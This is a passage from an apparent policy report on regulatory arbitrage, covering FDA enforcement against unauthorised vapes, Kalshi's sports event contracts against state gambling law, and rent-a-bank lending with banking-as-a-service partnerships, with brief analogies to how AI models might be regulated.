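The FDA (2025) rejected this reading of its policy in a letter to Reynolds's vaping subsidiary on 17 September. It wrote that it had no broad policy of tolerating unauthorised products and had already sent warnings about some with pending applications. It listed fines, seizure and court injunctions as possible penalties. According to Business Day, Reynolds said in October that it had postponed the test, but had decided to do so before the letter arrived. That may be true, since the FDA had also given BAT other reasons to wait by stepping up its raids on unauthorised vapes and promising faster reviews.

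Altria too had once considered synthetic nicotine products illegal without the FDA's approval, but it changed its position in April 2025. By October it was selling a new pouch, on! PLUS, online before the FDA had authorised it. The FDA later authorised six on! PLUS products in a trial of faster reviews (Ortega, *The FDA's evolving approach to youth-risk mitigation*). Philip Morris International, which makes the Zyn pouch, had said it might also sell products before authorisation, but decided to stay within the rules once the FDA promised to move faster.

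Like the unauthorised sellers, the tobacco companies began selling without waiting for a decision, though they did file applications. That wait is the main protection in a law that depends on review before sale.

### What the FDA relaxed in 2026

Until May 2026 the FDA had authorised vapes only in tobacco and menthol flavours, and had refused millions of applications for others. On 5 May the FDA (2026) authorised a mango pod and a blueberry pod from Glas, a small company in Los Angeles. Before using the device, the owner has to prove their age with a government ID and pair the device with a phone. It stops working away from the phone, and an app checks at random that the registered owner is using it.

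ABC News' *FDA's e-cigarette authorization* (2026) describes the six-page memo in which the FDA published its reasons a month later. Smokers who tried Glas vapes were much more likely to give up cigarettes over three months, but the fruit flavours did not work significantly better than a tobacco flavour. The FDA had previously expected flavoured products to show that extra benefit, and menthol vapes from Juul and NJOY had done so. It decided that Glas didn't need to, because the age check made it unlikely that young people would use the product. That decision is reasonable if the check works as well outside the company's tests, but it is hard to judge from the memo, which didn't give the number of smokers in the study.

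Three days after the Glas decision, the FDA (2026) made a much broader change, announcing that it would generally not prioritise enforcement against unauthorised vapes and pouches whose applications it had accepted for full review. For vapes in flavours other than tobacco, the application also had to contain the data needed to judge the effect on public health. The FDA could still act against devices that looked like toys or carried cartoon characters, and against products with unusual dangers, such as a very high nicotine content or a risk of fire. It also promised to publish a list of the products covered by this policy.

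Barry and Pollman thought that a credible promise not to enforce a rule could help a company as much as repealing it. This policy comes close, but it mostly helps established companies. In *FDA move allowing more e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches into U.S. blindsides officials* (Perrone, 2026), Brian King, a former head of the FDA's tobacco centre who now works for the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, says that few applications reach scientific review because that review requires detailed health data. One official expected 100 to 200 products to benefit at first, whereas Schoute and colleagues had counted 4,421 unauthorised products.

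The established companies had lobbied hard for the change. According to a letter from Senator Ron Wyden, which the Senate Finance Committee (2026) published, Reynolds donated $5 million to a political fund supporting President Trump on 30 April, and its general counsel had lunch with Trump on 2 May, six days before the FDA published the policy. Wyden, a Democrat, calls the donation a bribe. The White House said that Trump had consistently promised wider access to vapes. The dates don't prove that the donation bought the policy, but the process was unusual. Perrone reports that some of the FDA officials responsible for enforcing the vaping rules learned of the change only the night before.

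The health groups' lawsuit asks the federal court in Maryland to strike the policy down, as it did with a similar policy from 2017. Other cases are moving the law in the opposite direction. Anderson (2026) reports in *US court overturns FDA vape denials over unlawful rule* that an appeals court in August overturned the FDA's refusals of more than 1.2 million flavoured products. The court held that the agency had unlawfully applied a standard that amounted to a "de facto ban". In 2025 the Supreme Court had sided with the FDA in a case about similar refusals. The August ruling doesn't make the products legal, since each still needs an authorisation.

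Subsidiaries of Altria and Reynolds are challenging the FDA's review rule. Law360's *RJ Reynolds Wants In On Suit Over FDA Vape Review Rule* reports their claim that the agency breaks the law by missing its deadlines, holding back their products for years while illegal Chinese ones flood the market. Reynolds has also moved further into flavours. *Vape critics accuse RJ Reynolds of marketing to kids* (Lim, 2026) reports that in October a subsidiary was advertising fruit-flavoured Vuse pods with scented mailers. Critics compared the mailers to the "scratch and sniff" cigarette advertisements that the company agreed to suspend 20 years ago.

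### Why the sellers are hard to police

The FDA did not relax the rule for everyone. It still says it wants to remove vapes whose makers never applied for authorisation, and it can send warnings, fine manufacturers and shops, ask a court for an injunction, or seize goods at the border.

An injunction works against a company that the government can find and name. In October 2022 the Justice Department asked courts for injunctions against six vape companies, according to the Tobacco Law Blog. The Circana data for December 2025 still included 4,186 unauthorised disposable products, counting each barcode separately. If one seller closes, another can import much the same device, perhaps under another brand.

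Authorities can seize unauthorised vapes no matter who owns them. The largest operation so far seized vapes worth $86.5 million, about 1% of what BAT estimates Americans spend on disposables in a year. Importers also mislabel shipments to get them past customs.

The FDA often doesn't know who made unauthorised vapes. American tobacco manufacturers must register their factories and list their products, but foreign ones don't have to. In June 2026 the FDA (2026) proposed extending this requirement to foreign manufacturers, which it said would "level the playing field". Registration would help it trace products and inspect factories abroad. However, manufacturers that already ignore the authorisation rule may not register either, so the proposal still depends on customs stopping their shipments.

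BAT is trying to block imports through two cases at the US International Trade Commission, which can ban goods from entering the country. The company, which would gain from a ban, thinks that banning some disposables could shrink the illegal market by up to a third, though probably not before 2027, Asian Trader reports.

Shops seem a better chokepoint because they have premises and sell to the public, but there are many of them, and no single company handles their sales as Airbnb handles bookings. Schoute and colleagues add that shops can struggle to tell which products are legal, because a manufacturer may change the label of an authorised product without telling the public. That can explain some mistakes over tobacco and menthol vapes, but not over fruit and sweet ones, since none of those was authorised in December 2025. The FDA's new list may make checking harder, because shops will have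 to distinguish authorised products from those the agency merely tolerates.

Reynolds was far easier to deal with. The FDA wrote to a named vice president and to shops advertising Vuse One as "coming soon". A company with well-known brands and many other products before the same regulator has much more to lose than a small importer. Enforcement therefore tends to work best against the companies most likely to comply anyway, and their resentment gives them a reason to lobby for looser rules. Sellers of altered open-weight AI models could pose a similar problem, since shutting one down would leave the model available to the others.

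### Whether slow approval created the illegal market

Many supporters of vaping blame the FDA for the illegal market. Smoking and second-hand smoke kill more than 480,000 Americans a year, and most health researchers think vapes are much less harmful than cigarettes. *Making It Easier to Leave Cigarettes Behind*, by the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours lighter regulation, cites a 2026 Cochrane review of medical research that found strong evidence that nicotine vapes help more people quit for at least six months than patches or gum do. Supporters argue that smokers will buy illegal vapes if the FDA takes years to approve legal ones and refuses nearly all the flavours. R Street also cites a September 2026 report in which the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found lengthy reviews and gaps in how the FDA tracked them. Robyn Gougelet, a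 Juul vice president, told Perrone that flavoured vapes are on sale anyway, so the choice is whether to regulate them or leave the trade to smugglers.

Health groups reply that a missed deadline doesn't give anyone the right to sell. They say the FDA's mistake was leniency, because it left vapes on the market without review from 2016 and teenage use soared. They expect the 2026 policy to have the same effect.

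Later figures give that prediction only mixed support. Vaping among high school students had fallen to 7.8% by 2024, even though sales of disposables had tripled since early 2020, so adults must have bought much of the increase. Perrone attributes the decline among students partly to the pandemic and partly to new state and federal restrictions, so the decline doesn't show that flavours are harmless to teenagers. Nearly all the young people who still vape use flavoured products, according to Truth Initiative.

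Slow FDA decisions explain the tobacco companies' behaviour better than they explain the sale of unauthorised disposables. Vuse One's application had been pending for about three years when BAT announced the test, and Philip Morris International held back when it expected quicker decisions. Many makers of disposables never applied. A faster FDA would probably have refused most of their flavours sooner, but the vapes would have stayed on sale unless it also found a way to remove them. To draw their customers into the legal market, the FDA would have had to approve flavours people wanted, as it began to do with Glas.

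## Prediction markets against licensed sportsbooks

Kalshi, a New York company, lets people across the United States bet on football games without a gambling licence from any state. It says it doesn't need one because it runs a federally supervised financial exchange. FanDuel and DraftKings, the two largest American sports-betting companies, built their businesses on state licences and then, in late 2025, began copying Kalshi. Courts are still deciding whether Kalshi is right. By early December 2026, one federal appeals court had sided with the company and three with the states.

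### How a sports contract works

Kalshi sells "event contracts", which pay $1 if something happens and nothing if it doesn't. Suppose a contract on Tampa Bay beating Carolina costs 40 cents. The buyer gains 60 cents if Tampa Bay wins and loses 40 cents otherwise, so before fees the price is fair if Tampa Bay has a 40% chance of winning. Another customer takes the other side by paying 60 cents for "no". The price moves with traders' opinions until the contract expires, and customers can sell before then.

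A bookmaker offering odds of 3 to 2 would give the buyer the same payoff. But the bookmaker sets the odds and takes the other side of the bet, while Kalshi mostly matches customers with each other and charges fees. Kalshi sometimes takes part in the trades itself, according to the law professor Steve Vladeck (2026) in *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess*.

Customers can also bet on the winning margin or on whether a particular player will score, and they can combine several predictions for a larger payout. Judge Roth, dissenting in the Third Circuit's *KalshiEX LLC v. Flaherty* (2026), looked up a Tampa Bay game on Kalshi and found the choices "virtually indistinguishable" from those at DraftKings and FanDuel. Kalshi has advertised itself as "the first app for legal sports betting in all 50 states".

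The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal agency that oversees futures and similar markets, approved Kalshi's exchange in 2020. The two then fought in court over election contracts, and in October 2024 an appeals court let Kalshi sell them (Saunders 2026, *Bad Bets*). A competitor introduced sports contracts that December, and Kalshi followed a month later, much as Uber had waited for Lyft to put unlicensed drivers on the road before doing the same.

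Sports soon became nearly all of Kalshi's business. They made up over 90% of its trades in 2025 and 95% of its revenue, according to the Ninth Circuit's *KalshiEX, LLC v. Assad* (2026). Jacobs, McKay and Salley cite a slightly lower figure, 89% of $263.5 million in fees. Investors recently valued the company at $40 billion.

In a December 2026 court filing, Kalshi said the prediction market industry's "notional" volume was billions of dollars a day. Notional volume counts each contract at its full payout, even if the buyer paid only a few cents, and counts it again each time it changes hands. Americans bet almost $150 billion on sports in 2024, or about $400 million a day, but that figure counts the money staked, so comparing the two doesn't show whether prediction markets have overtaken sportsbooks.

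### The federal law and the state duties

Kalshi's legal argument depends on the word "swap". Swaps became notorious in 2008, when credit default swaps, which are insurance-like deals between financial firms, collapsed. Congress responded by putting swaps under the CFTC's oversight (Fortune, 2026). The law's very broad definition includes a contract whose payment depends on an event "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence".

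Kalshi argues that a contract on the result of a football game is a swap, because the result has consequences for sponsors, advertisers and television networks. The CFTC has "exclusive jurisdiction" over swaps traded on the exchanges it approves, including Kalshi's. Kalshi concludes that state gambling laws can't apply to contracts traded there, even if the same bet at a casino would need a state licence.

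An approved exchange can start selling a new contract the business day after it certifies to the CFTC that the contract complies with the law. The CFTC may then review the contract and prohibit it. In 2011 the agency adopted a regulation against contracts involving "gaming", but never used it to stop Kalshi's sports contracts.

Kalshi once read the law much as the states do. During the fight over election contracts, it told the court that "Congress did not want sports betting to be conducted on derivatives markets". This helped its case by letting it present elections as different from games. The Ninth Circuit attributed Kalshi's later change of position to its new business strategy and the revenue it brought in.

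If Kalshi is right, it avoids several duties that licensed sportsbooks have:

- Sportsbooks need a licence, and state regulators can refuse or revoke it if they think the company unsuitable.
- They pay state gambling taxes, which many states spend on public programmes.
- In many states they must turn away anyone under 21, while Kalshi accepts customers from 18.
- They must follow state rules against gambling addiction and limits on what people can bet on. New Jersey, for example, forbids bets on college games that take place in the state or involve a New Jersey college team.

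Kalshi must still follow the CFTC's rules, but these mainly cover fair and orderly trading. The state age limit and addiction rules mostly protect customers, who may judge the risk poorly. In their brief to the Ninth Circuit, the states cited research that people who start gambling young are more likely to develop a problem. State taxes benefit residents who may never place a bet, and the licensing rules also protect established sportsbooks from competition, as taxi licences did for taxi operators. Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, treats the dispute as one about free markets.

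### FanDuel and DraftKings follow Kalshi

On 12 November 2025, FanDuel surrendered its Nevada licence and DraftKings withdrew its applications for one. Both had already been preparing to enter prediction markets. The Nevada Independent's *DraftKings, FanDuel agree to abandon Nevada in favor of prediction markets* reports that FanDuel's owner, Flutter, had formed a partnership with the Chicago Mercantile Exchange in August and that DraftKings had agreed in October to buy Railbird, a small prediction company.

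The two companies gave up fairly little by leaving Nevada. Neither ran its main online sportsbook there, partly because Nevada makes customers register for betting accounts in person. A sportsbook in a Las Vegas hotel carried FanDuel's name, but another company managed it. We can't tell from their exit whether either company would give up a licence in a state where it earns a lot.

Both companies said they would sell sports contracts only where sports betting was not legal, and they kept to that limit when they launched their prediction apps in December 2025. FanDuel's spokesman described the opportunity as lying "outside of regulated states". The limit is less restrained than it sounds, because the contracts get around the prohibition on sports betting in states such as California and Texas. It also keeps the new apps from competing with the companies' own sportsbooks and makes trouble less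 likely with the states that license them.

The sportsbooks' motive for imitating Kalshi seems to differ from that of British American Tobacco, which had lost sales to unauthorised vapes before it planned one of its own. DraftKings' chief executive, Jason Robins, said that companies like Kalshi had flourished because large states such as Texas and California had not legalised sports betting. If so, many of Kalshi's customers had no licensed sportsbook to leave. Kalshi may have taken some business from sportsbooks elsewhere, but it also showed them how to reach tens of millions of people they couldn't legally sell to before. Incumbents can therefore weaken a restriction by imitating a startup even if they have lost few customers to it.

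In the *Order Granting Motion to Dissolve Preliminary Injunction* that November, Judge Andrew Gordon of the federal trial court in Nevada removed the protection from state regulators that Kalshi had won seven months earlier. He warned that if Kalshi's view of the law prevailed, there was a real chance that Nevada's regulated firms "will abandon their current model" and become federal exchanges themselves. He cited FanDuel and DraftKings as evidence.

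Nevada's casinos have so far fought Kalshi instead. Their trade group, the Nevada Resort Association, joined the lawsuit on the state's side, and casino associations also supported New Jersey. Nevada's regulators have given the casinos a strong reason not to follow FanDuel. *Flutter Entertainment, FanDuel Sportsbooks, and DraftKings Update* (Dreitzer, 2025) warned licence holders that they could face discipline for selling sports contracts in another state without following that state's rules, or even for working with a company that did. A firm with a large casino in Las Vegas can't ignore that warning as easily as FanDuel could. The warning doesn't affect Kalshi because it has no Nevada licence.

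### Why the courts disagree

Nevada and New Jersey both ordered Kalshi to stop in March 2025. Kalshi sued both states and asked for injunctions, court orders that would prevent them from enforcing their gambling laws while the cases continued. Most of the important rulings since then have been about these temporary orders. Front Office Sports' *Judge Erases Kalshi's Early Win in Legal Fight With Nevada* notes that other companies, including Robinhood and Crypto.com, were fighting similar cases.

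Kalshi won its biggest victory on 6 April 2026 in the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey. Two of the three judges read the definition of a swap more or less literally. They reasoned that a contract on a game is a swap because the game can have economic consequences, and that Congress had created the CFTC partly to replace a patchwork of state rules. New Jersey's attorney general, Jennifer Davenport, complained that the decision let some companies sell sports gambling without "the careful gaming rules that everyone else follows", according to Bloomberg Government's *Kalshi Stays Free of New Jersey Regs With Appeals Court Win* (2026).

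Judge Roth objected that the definition would also cover a bet between neighbours on a game of ping-pong, since one of them would end up richer. Ordinary people may trade swaps only on an approved exchange, so the neighbours would be committing a felony. The majority called such examples far-fetched and pointed out that federal regulators can define swaps more narrowly.

The Ninth Circuit, which covers Nevada, ruled for the state on 28 August. The judges thought that in ordinary speech the Super Bowl is an event, while a particular team's winning it is an outcome. They also compared a Las Vegas sportsbook bet on the Raiders winning by more than 7.5 points with a Kalshi contract on the same result. In both cases the customer risks money and collects a larger sum if the Raiders win by that margin. The judges accepted that the words alone could support Kalshi's reading, but they did not believe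 that Congress had meant to overturn decades of state gambling law through a definition in a Wall Street reform bill.

I find the Ninth Circuit's account of what Congress intended more convincing, but the Third Circuit's reading is closer to the words of the law. The rulings also differ partly because the courts applied different tests. In the Third Circuit, a company seeking an injunction needs only a "reasonable" chance of winning its case, which can be less than even, while the Ninth Circuit asked whether Kalshi was likely to win.

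Two more appeals courts have since ruled for the states. The Sixth Circuit ruled against Kalshi after hearing Ohio's and Tennessee's cases together in July. O'Boyle (2026) reported in *Sixth Circuit Judge To Kalshi* that one judge asked why the company was so "disparaging" about state regulation. On 17 November the Fourth Circuit voted two to one to let Maryland pursue Kalshi, according to Raymond (2026) in *Kalshi loses bid to prevent Maryland from policing prediction market*. The two judges in the majority gave different reasons, and Kalshi responded that its opponents had no coherent argument.

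### The CFTC takes Kalshi's side

The CFTC was more cautious at first, advising exchanges in September 2025 to plan for the possibility that states would act against their sports contracts. By February 2026 it was supporting the companies in court. Its chairman, Michael Selig, wrote that the agency "will no longer sit idly by" while "overzealous" states undermined its authority, as Bloomberg Law's *Kalshi Sued by Nevada After Ninth Circuit Clears the Way* reports. The CFTC later sued states directly, including Utah and Louisiana.

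The CFTC's suit against Utah, filed in late October 2026, protected Kalshi only briefly. A day later, Utah prosecutors charged Kalshi and its two co-founders with felonies, Vladeck writes. The sportsbooks withdrew their contracts from the state, and then Kalshi stopped selling sports contracts and some others there. Gouker (2026) reports in *Kalshi Doesn't Want SCOTUS To Take Case Yet, But Nevada Does* that prosecutors dropped the charges.

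Barry and Pollman's point about prison applies here. Kalshi, a company worth $40 billion, could easily pay the fine of up to $100,000 that New Jersey's law allows for a violation, but its founders could not treat a felony charge as a business expense. Utah is also a small market, so Kalshi gave up little by leaving. It might fight longer over California or New York, where it faces cases that could bring large financial penalties.

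The CFTC has also made it harder for exchanges to follow state law. Kalshi had told the Ninth Circuit that blocking Nevadans would break a federal rule requiring "impartial access" to its exchange. The judges saw no evidence that the CFTC would punish an exchange for following state law. Licensed sportsbooks already use geofencing, which blocks customers by location, and the judges wrote that Kalshi refused to do the same because it "seeks a competitive advantage over its competitors". But by November the CFTC was pushing exchanges to ease their geographic restrictions, according to The Defiant's *Kalshi Loses Maryland Sports-Betting Appeal in Split Ruling* (2026). An exchange that blocks Nevadans to avoid possible prosecution by the state may now displease the CFTC.

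On 4 December the CFTC changed its regulation on contracts involving gaming, as Newsroom America reported in *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026). Yang reports in *Kalshi Asks Supreme Court to Delay Review of Prediction Markets Case* that the new rules explicitly put sports contracts under federal jurisdiction. The Ninth Circuit had ruled against Kalshi partly because of the old regulation, so the change may help the company in that court.

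It probably won't be enough by itself, because the Ninth Circuit also held that sports bets are not swaps and declined to defer to the CFTC's view of what counts as gaming. The agency has proposed another rule that would define part of the law's language in more detail. That rule could matter more, because Congress expressly allowed federal regulators to "further define" swaps.

### Waiting for the Supreme Court

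New Jersey has asked the US Supreme Court to overturn the Third Circuit's decision. Ohio and 38 other states support the request, as do the National Football League and the Cabazon Band, a Native American tribe (Tupikova, 2026, *39 States, the Cabazon Band and the NFL Ask the Supreme Court*). Nevada also wants the court to take up the issue, even though it won in the Ninth Circuit. In a filing on 7 December, it supported Crypto.com's request for the court to hear the case that the company had lost to Nevada.

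Kalshi asked the Supreme Court the same day to wait. It wants the justices to deny New Jersey's request, vacate the rulings of the Sixth and Ninth Circuits, and have those courts reconsider in light of the CFTC's new rules. Gouker thinks this could help Kalshi win better decisions in the lower courts and delay a possible defeat in the Supreme Court. It would also give the company more time to grow in the states that haven't managed to stop it.

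The long delay has produced different markets in different states. In New Jersey, licensed sportsbooks must follow the state's rules, but the injunction protects Kalshi from them. Nevada's regulators say they have restricted every unlicensed prediction market they knew of in the state, so firms there face roughly the same rule. A company in Kalshi's position can use its revenue from New Jersey to pay for its legal fight in Nevada.

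State regulators can sue the company, but they have fewer ways to challenge a federal regulator that simply lets a product go on sale. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Prediction Markets and Regulation by Non-Enforcement* argues that when the CFTC accepts an exchange's own certification, it may take no final action that anyone can contest in court. Because the agency was also defending prediction markets against the states, the article raises the possibility of "regulatory collusion with an upstart industry". A more innocent explanation is that the CFTC under President Trump believes in these markets and wants to regulate them itself. Either way, no legislature has voted to replace the states' gambling rules. Saunders wants Congress to settle the matter by passing the Prediction Markets Security and Integrity Act.

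An AI company could benefit from a similar dispute if a state required a safeguard and a friendly federal agency claimed sole authority to regulate the product. The company would then have a reason to choose the less demanding regulator, and rivals that followed the state's rule would have a reason to do the same.

If the Supreme Court sides with Kalshi, licensed sportsbooks will have a reason to switch to prediction markets in every state where they now pay gambling taxes and turn away customers under 21. FanDuel and DraftKings already have the apps they would need. If the states win, Kalshi will have to get licences or block customers in states that forbid its contracts. The Ninth Circuit thought a company of Kalshi's size could afford the geofencing.

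## Lenders and apps built on rented bank charters

Kalshi claims that its own federal approval frees it from state gambling law. Some American lenders instead get around state limits on interest by having a bank make their loans, because a bank's charter (its licence to operate) can let it charge rates that the borrower's state forbids other lenders to charge. Payments apps also rent charters, so that they can offer accounts without becoming banks. Renting a charter is the closest of the older cases to renting an AI model, because the startup's product runs on a regulated company that its customers hardly notice.

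### How a lender charges more than the state allows

Most states limit the interest on small consumer loans. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled that a national bank (one with a federal charter) could charge customers in other states any interest rate its home state allowed. Congress gave state-chartered banks the same power in 1980, in the Depository Institutions Deregulation and Monetary Control Act (DIDMCA), and many banks are now based in states with no limit. A lender that is not a bank must follow the law of the state where the borrower lives.

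Suppose someone wants to borrow $1,000 and repay it in 12 equal monthly instalments, in a state that caps interest at 36% a year. PYMNTS's *Trade Groups Sue Oregon Over Law That Could Reshape Interstate Lending* (2026) gives this as Oregon's cap on loans of up to $50,000. At 36%, each instalment would be about $100 and the interest would come to $206. With a partner bank, the lender can do this instead:

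1. The lender advertises the loan, takes the application and decides whether the borrower qualifies, using criteria the bank has approved.
2. The bank, in a state with no cap, lends the $1,000 at 150%. Each instalment is now about $165, and the interest comes to $982.
3. A few days later the bank sells the lender 95% of the right to the repayments. If the borrower pays in full, the lender gets about $933 of the interest and the bank gets $49, before fees.

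The lender has earned more than four times the interest the state would have let it charge. Federal banking regulations help because, under them, a rate that was legal when the bank made the loan stays legal after the bank sells the loan.

*Tenth Circuit Limits Rent-a-Bank Schemes*, an article from the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, gives rates of 100%, 500% and higher for such loans. The lender may take as much as 96% of the profit. These are extreme cases, and many companies use partner banks for loans with rates below 36%, partly to offer the same terms everywhere. Defenders of the expensive loans argue that people with bad credit would otherwise get no loan or a worse one. But a rate cap is supposed to protect people desperate enough to accept a bad loan, so strong demand doesn't show that the cap is useless.

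Some lenders that had worked under state licences copied the arrangement. In 2019 California capped interest at roughly 36% on loans of $2,500 to $10,000. Elevate and Enova, which lent there at higher rates, told investors they expected to continue lending there through partner banks. But most mainstream banks don't make loans far above state caps, according to NCLC. They probably lost few customers to lenders charging 150%.

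### How an app offers bank accounts

A payments app usually can't hold insured deposits, so it works with a bank that can, often through a middleman whose software connects the two. Suppose 1,000 customers each put $500 into the app. The bank may hold the money in one pooled account of $500,000, while the app or the middleman keeps the record of each customer's balance. When a customer spends $40 with the app's debit card, the bank pays the shop, and whoever keeps the records lowers that customer's balance to $460.

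The partner bank also collects a fee on each card purchase and shares it with the app. Federal law caps these fees for large banks but exempts those with less than $10 billion in assets. Apps therefore have a reason to pick small banks, which can have trouble supervising fast-growing technology companies. S&P Global counts more than 50 U.S. institutions that rent out their services this way, which is known as "banking as a service".

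The bank remains legally responsible for checking customers' identities and watching for money laundering, even when the app company does much of the work. Unlike the 150% lender, the app company may do this work badly without particularly wanting to avoid the rules, simply because it wants to grow quickly and the bank isn't checking.

### Lighter rules or better technology

A startup in this position may be growing because it avoids a costly rule or because people like its product. Mortgages offer some evidence on how much each matters. Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2018), in *Fintech, regulatory arbitrage, and the rise of shadow banks*, studied "shadow banks", which lend without taking deposits and so avoid much of banking regulation. These lenders did not rent a charter, but they competed with banks under stricter rules. The shadow banks' share of new home loans nearly doubled between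 2007 and 2015.

Banks came under more pressure in four ways over that period. They had to hold more capital, and new rules made it more expensive for them to own the right to collect mortgage payments for other investors. They also faced lawsuits over old mortgages, and a tougher regulator took over some of them when the Office of Thrift Supervision closed. Each change affected some banks, and therefore some places, more than others. Buchak and colleagues compared how lending changed across those places. In all four comparisons, banks retreated more where the burden was heavier, and shadow banks filled part of the gap.

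They then built a model of the mortgage market to estimate how much each cause contributed. In the model, regulation accounts for about 60% of the shadow banks' growth and technology for about 30%. The split depends on the model's assumptions, so the four comparisons are firmer evidence. Shadow banks that lent online charged 0.14 to 0.16 percentage points more than other lenders, or roughly $375 a year on a $250,000 mortgage. Their borrowers seem to have been paying for convenience, which suggests that they valued the technology.

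The mortgage banks lost customers mainly because their own rules became stricter, while the shadow banks' rules stayed much the same. An AI company that adds safeguards could lose customers in the same way, even if none of its rivals removes any. But shadow banks still had to meet some common standards. They sold most of their loans to investors with backing from Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac or a government agency, and those backers decide what kinds of mortgage they will accept.

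### Asking who really made the loan

Courts can decide which company is the "true lender", whatever the contract says. If it is the non-bank company, the rate cap in the borrower's state applies. The most common test is which company has the "predominant economic interest" in the loan, but courts also consider who designed the loan, found the borrower, provided the money and bears the losses. In the example above, the non-bank lender does most of the work and owns 95% of the repayments, so a court could well decide that it made the loan and that the 150% rate was illegal.

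NCLC counts more than thirty court decisions that recognise the doctrine, and ten states have written it into at least some of their lending laws. Colorado used it against two online lenders, Avant and Marlette, whose partner banks were in Utah and New Jersey. In a 2020 settlement, the companies agreed to charge no more than 36% on the loans covered.

The doctrine works less well as a general rule because who counts as the true lender depends on the details of each arrangement. A lender can let the bank keep a larger share of the loans or make more of the decisions, and the state then has to argue its case again. In 2020 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, tried to settle this with a rule that treated a bank as the true lender if the contract named it as the lender or it funded the loan. Almost any rent-a-bank arrangement could have met that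 test. Congress repealed the rule the following year.

### Colorado opts out

DIDMCA lets a state opt out of the provision that allows state-chartered banks to charge borrowers in other states the interest rates their home state permits. Only Iowa and Puerto Rico had an opt-out in force when Colorado passed one in 2023. Three banking associations sued, and in mid-2024 a federal judge stopped Colorado from enforcing its rate caps on loans from out-of-state banks.

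The case depends on what Congress meant by loans "made in such State". The banks say a loan is made where the bank is, in which case Colorado's opt-out can't apply to loans from a bank in Utah. A panel of the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Colorado, disagreed in November 2025. It reasoned that making a loan takes both a lender and a borrower, so a loan to someone in Colorado is made in Colorado as well as in the bank's state.

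After that decision, Colorado Banker, the state bankers' association's magazine, advised that lending programmes would have to stop accepting Coloradans unless their loans complied with the caps. It also pointed out that national banks had become more valuable as partners, because the opt-out applies only to state-chartered banks. Most high-cost rent-a-bank lending now uses state-chartered banks, so the opt-out could remove much of it at first. But lenders would have a strong reason to look for a willing national bank instead.

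On 2 April 2026 the Tenth Circuit (2026) agreed to rehear the case with all its eligible judges. Its order threw out the panel's judgment and in effect restored the 2024 injunction, according to Orrick's *Tenth Circuit grants en banc review in Colorado DIDMCA opt-out case* (2026). The Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor reports that the court asked both sides whether the phrase "loans made in such State" is ambiguous, and whether it should presume that Congress did not mean to override state law.

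Berry (2026) reported in *Judges seem poised to side with banks on state rate caps* that the judges were sceptical of Colorado's position at the hearing on 18 August. The court does not appear to have ruled yet. In the meantime, a Colorado bank lending at home must follow Colorado's caps, while a state-chartered bank from Utah can ignore them. If Colorado finally lost, its opt-out would have little effect, since it would apply only to banks that already have to obey the state's law. Other states would also have less reason to opt out. Maryland, Nevada and Minnesota were among the states that had considered it.

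### Making the bank responsible for its partners

Federal regulators can also put pressure on the bank, whatever a court decides about the true lender. In June 2023 the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the OCC issued joint guidance on how banks should manage the outside companies they work with. They expected a bank to investigate a partner before signing a contract and monitor it afterwards, more closely if its failure could seriously hurt the bank or its customers. Guidance isn't binding, but examiners can order a bank to fix practices they consider unsafe or illegal.

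Federal regulators took enforcement action against many of the banks that served apps. Wang and Mason (2024) found that such banks received 13.5% of the severe enforcement actions federal regulators issued in 2023. These banks made up roughly 1% of American banks, if there were only a little over 50 of them. Banking Dive lists orders against Blue Ridge, Cross River, First Fed, Lineage, Piermont and Sutton, among others.

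In June 2024, Evolve Bank & Trust, a small bank in Arkansas, received one of the most detailed orders. Examiners had found in August 2023 that it had no effective system for managing the risks of its partnerships with financial technology companies, or fintechs. The Federal Reserve and the state's banking department required Evolve to improve its record-keeping and its checks on customers, and to hire an outside reviewer to assess whether its partners' products complied with consumer law. The board also had to approve in writing every new fintech partner and every new product with an existing one.

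Because of these orders, several banks decided the business wasn't worth the trouble. Blue Ridge dropped more than a dozen partners but still received a second order in January 2024, over its anti-money-laundering controls. It then left the business altogether. American Banker's *Blue Ridge, which erred with fintechs, exits consent order* quotes the bank's chief executive, Billy Beale: "We just threw BaaS [banking as a service] out the door." The OCC released the bank from the order after almost 23 months. Banking Dive reports that Five Star Bank and Metropolitan Commercial Bank also decided to leave, and that Metropolitan cited rising regulatory standards as a reason.

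The regulators could affect many apps at once, while they were still operating, without finding and suing each one. But they had little direct authority over the apps. Orders usually didn't name the fintech involved, and an app that lost one bank could look for another that scrutinized it less. Alexandra Steinberg Barrage, a lawyer at Troutman Pepper, told Banking Dive that banks wanted regulators to deal with fintechs much more directly. That was reasonable, since the banks carried the legal risk for another company's work, but they had also chosen their partners and earned money from them.

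### The Synapse collapse

Synapse, a middleman, connected about 100 fintech platforms with four partner banks, including Evolve and Lineage, according to PYMNTS's *Former Synapse Partner Lineage Bank Agrees to FDIC Consent Order*. It kept many of the records of which customers owned the money in the banks' pooled accounts. Synapse filed for bankruptcy in April 2024, and in May it cut off Evolve's access to its system. Evolve could no longer tell who owned what, so it froze the accounts.

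More than 100,000 people lost access to about $265 million. Some had kept their wages or savings in apps such as Yotta. The bankruptcy trustee, Jelena McWilliams, a former chair of the FDIC, compared the records and estimated that the banks held between $65 million and $96 million less than customers were owed. Synapse and Evolve blamed each other for the missing money.

Deposit insurance didn't help, because it pays when a bank fails and none of these banks had failed. Many customers hadn't understood this, since the apps advertised FDIC insurance. The banks began returning the money they could match to a person, but some customers got back very little. CNBC reported in November 2024 that 13,725 Yotta customers who had deposited $64.9 million were being offered a total of $11.8 million.

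The Federal Reserve said its order against Evolve was unrelated to Synapse's bankruptcy. Still, its examiners had found serious weaknesses at Evolve nine months before the accounts froze, and the order came a month after the freeze. The FDIC had also put Lineage under an order in early 2024. Regulators had identified the right banks, but they acted too slowly and had no direct control over Synapse, which kept the records. In September 2024 the FDIC proposed requiring banks to keep accurate daily records of who owns the money in pooled accounts, even when a middleman does the bookkeeping.

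### Lighter supervision since 2025

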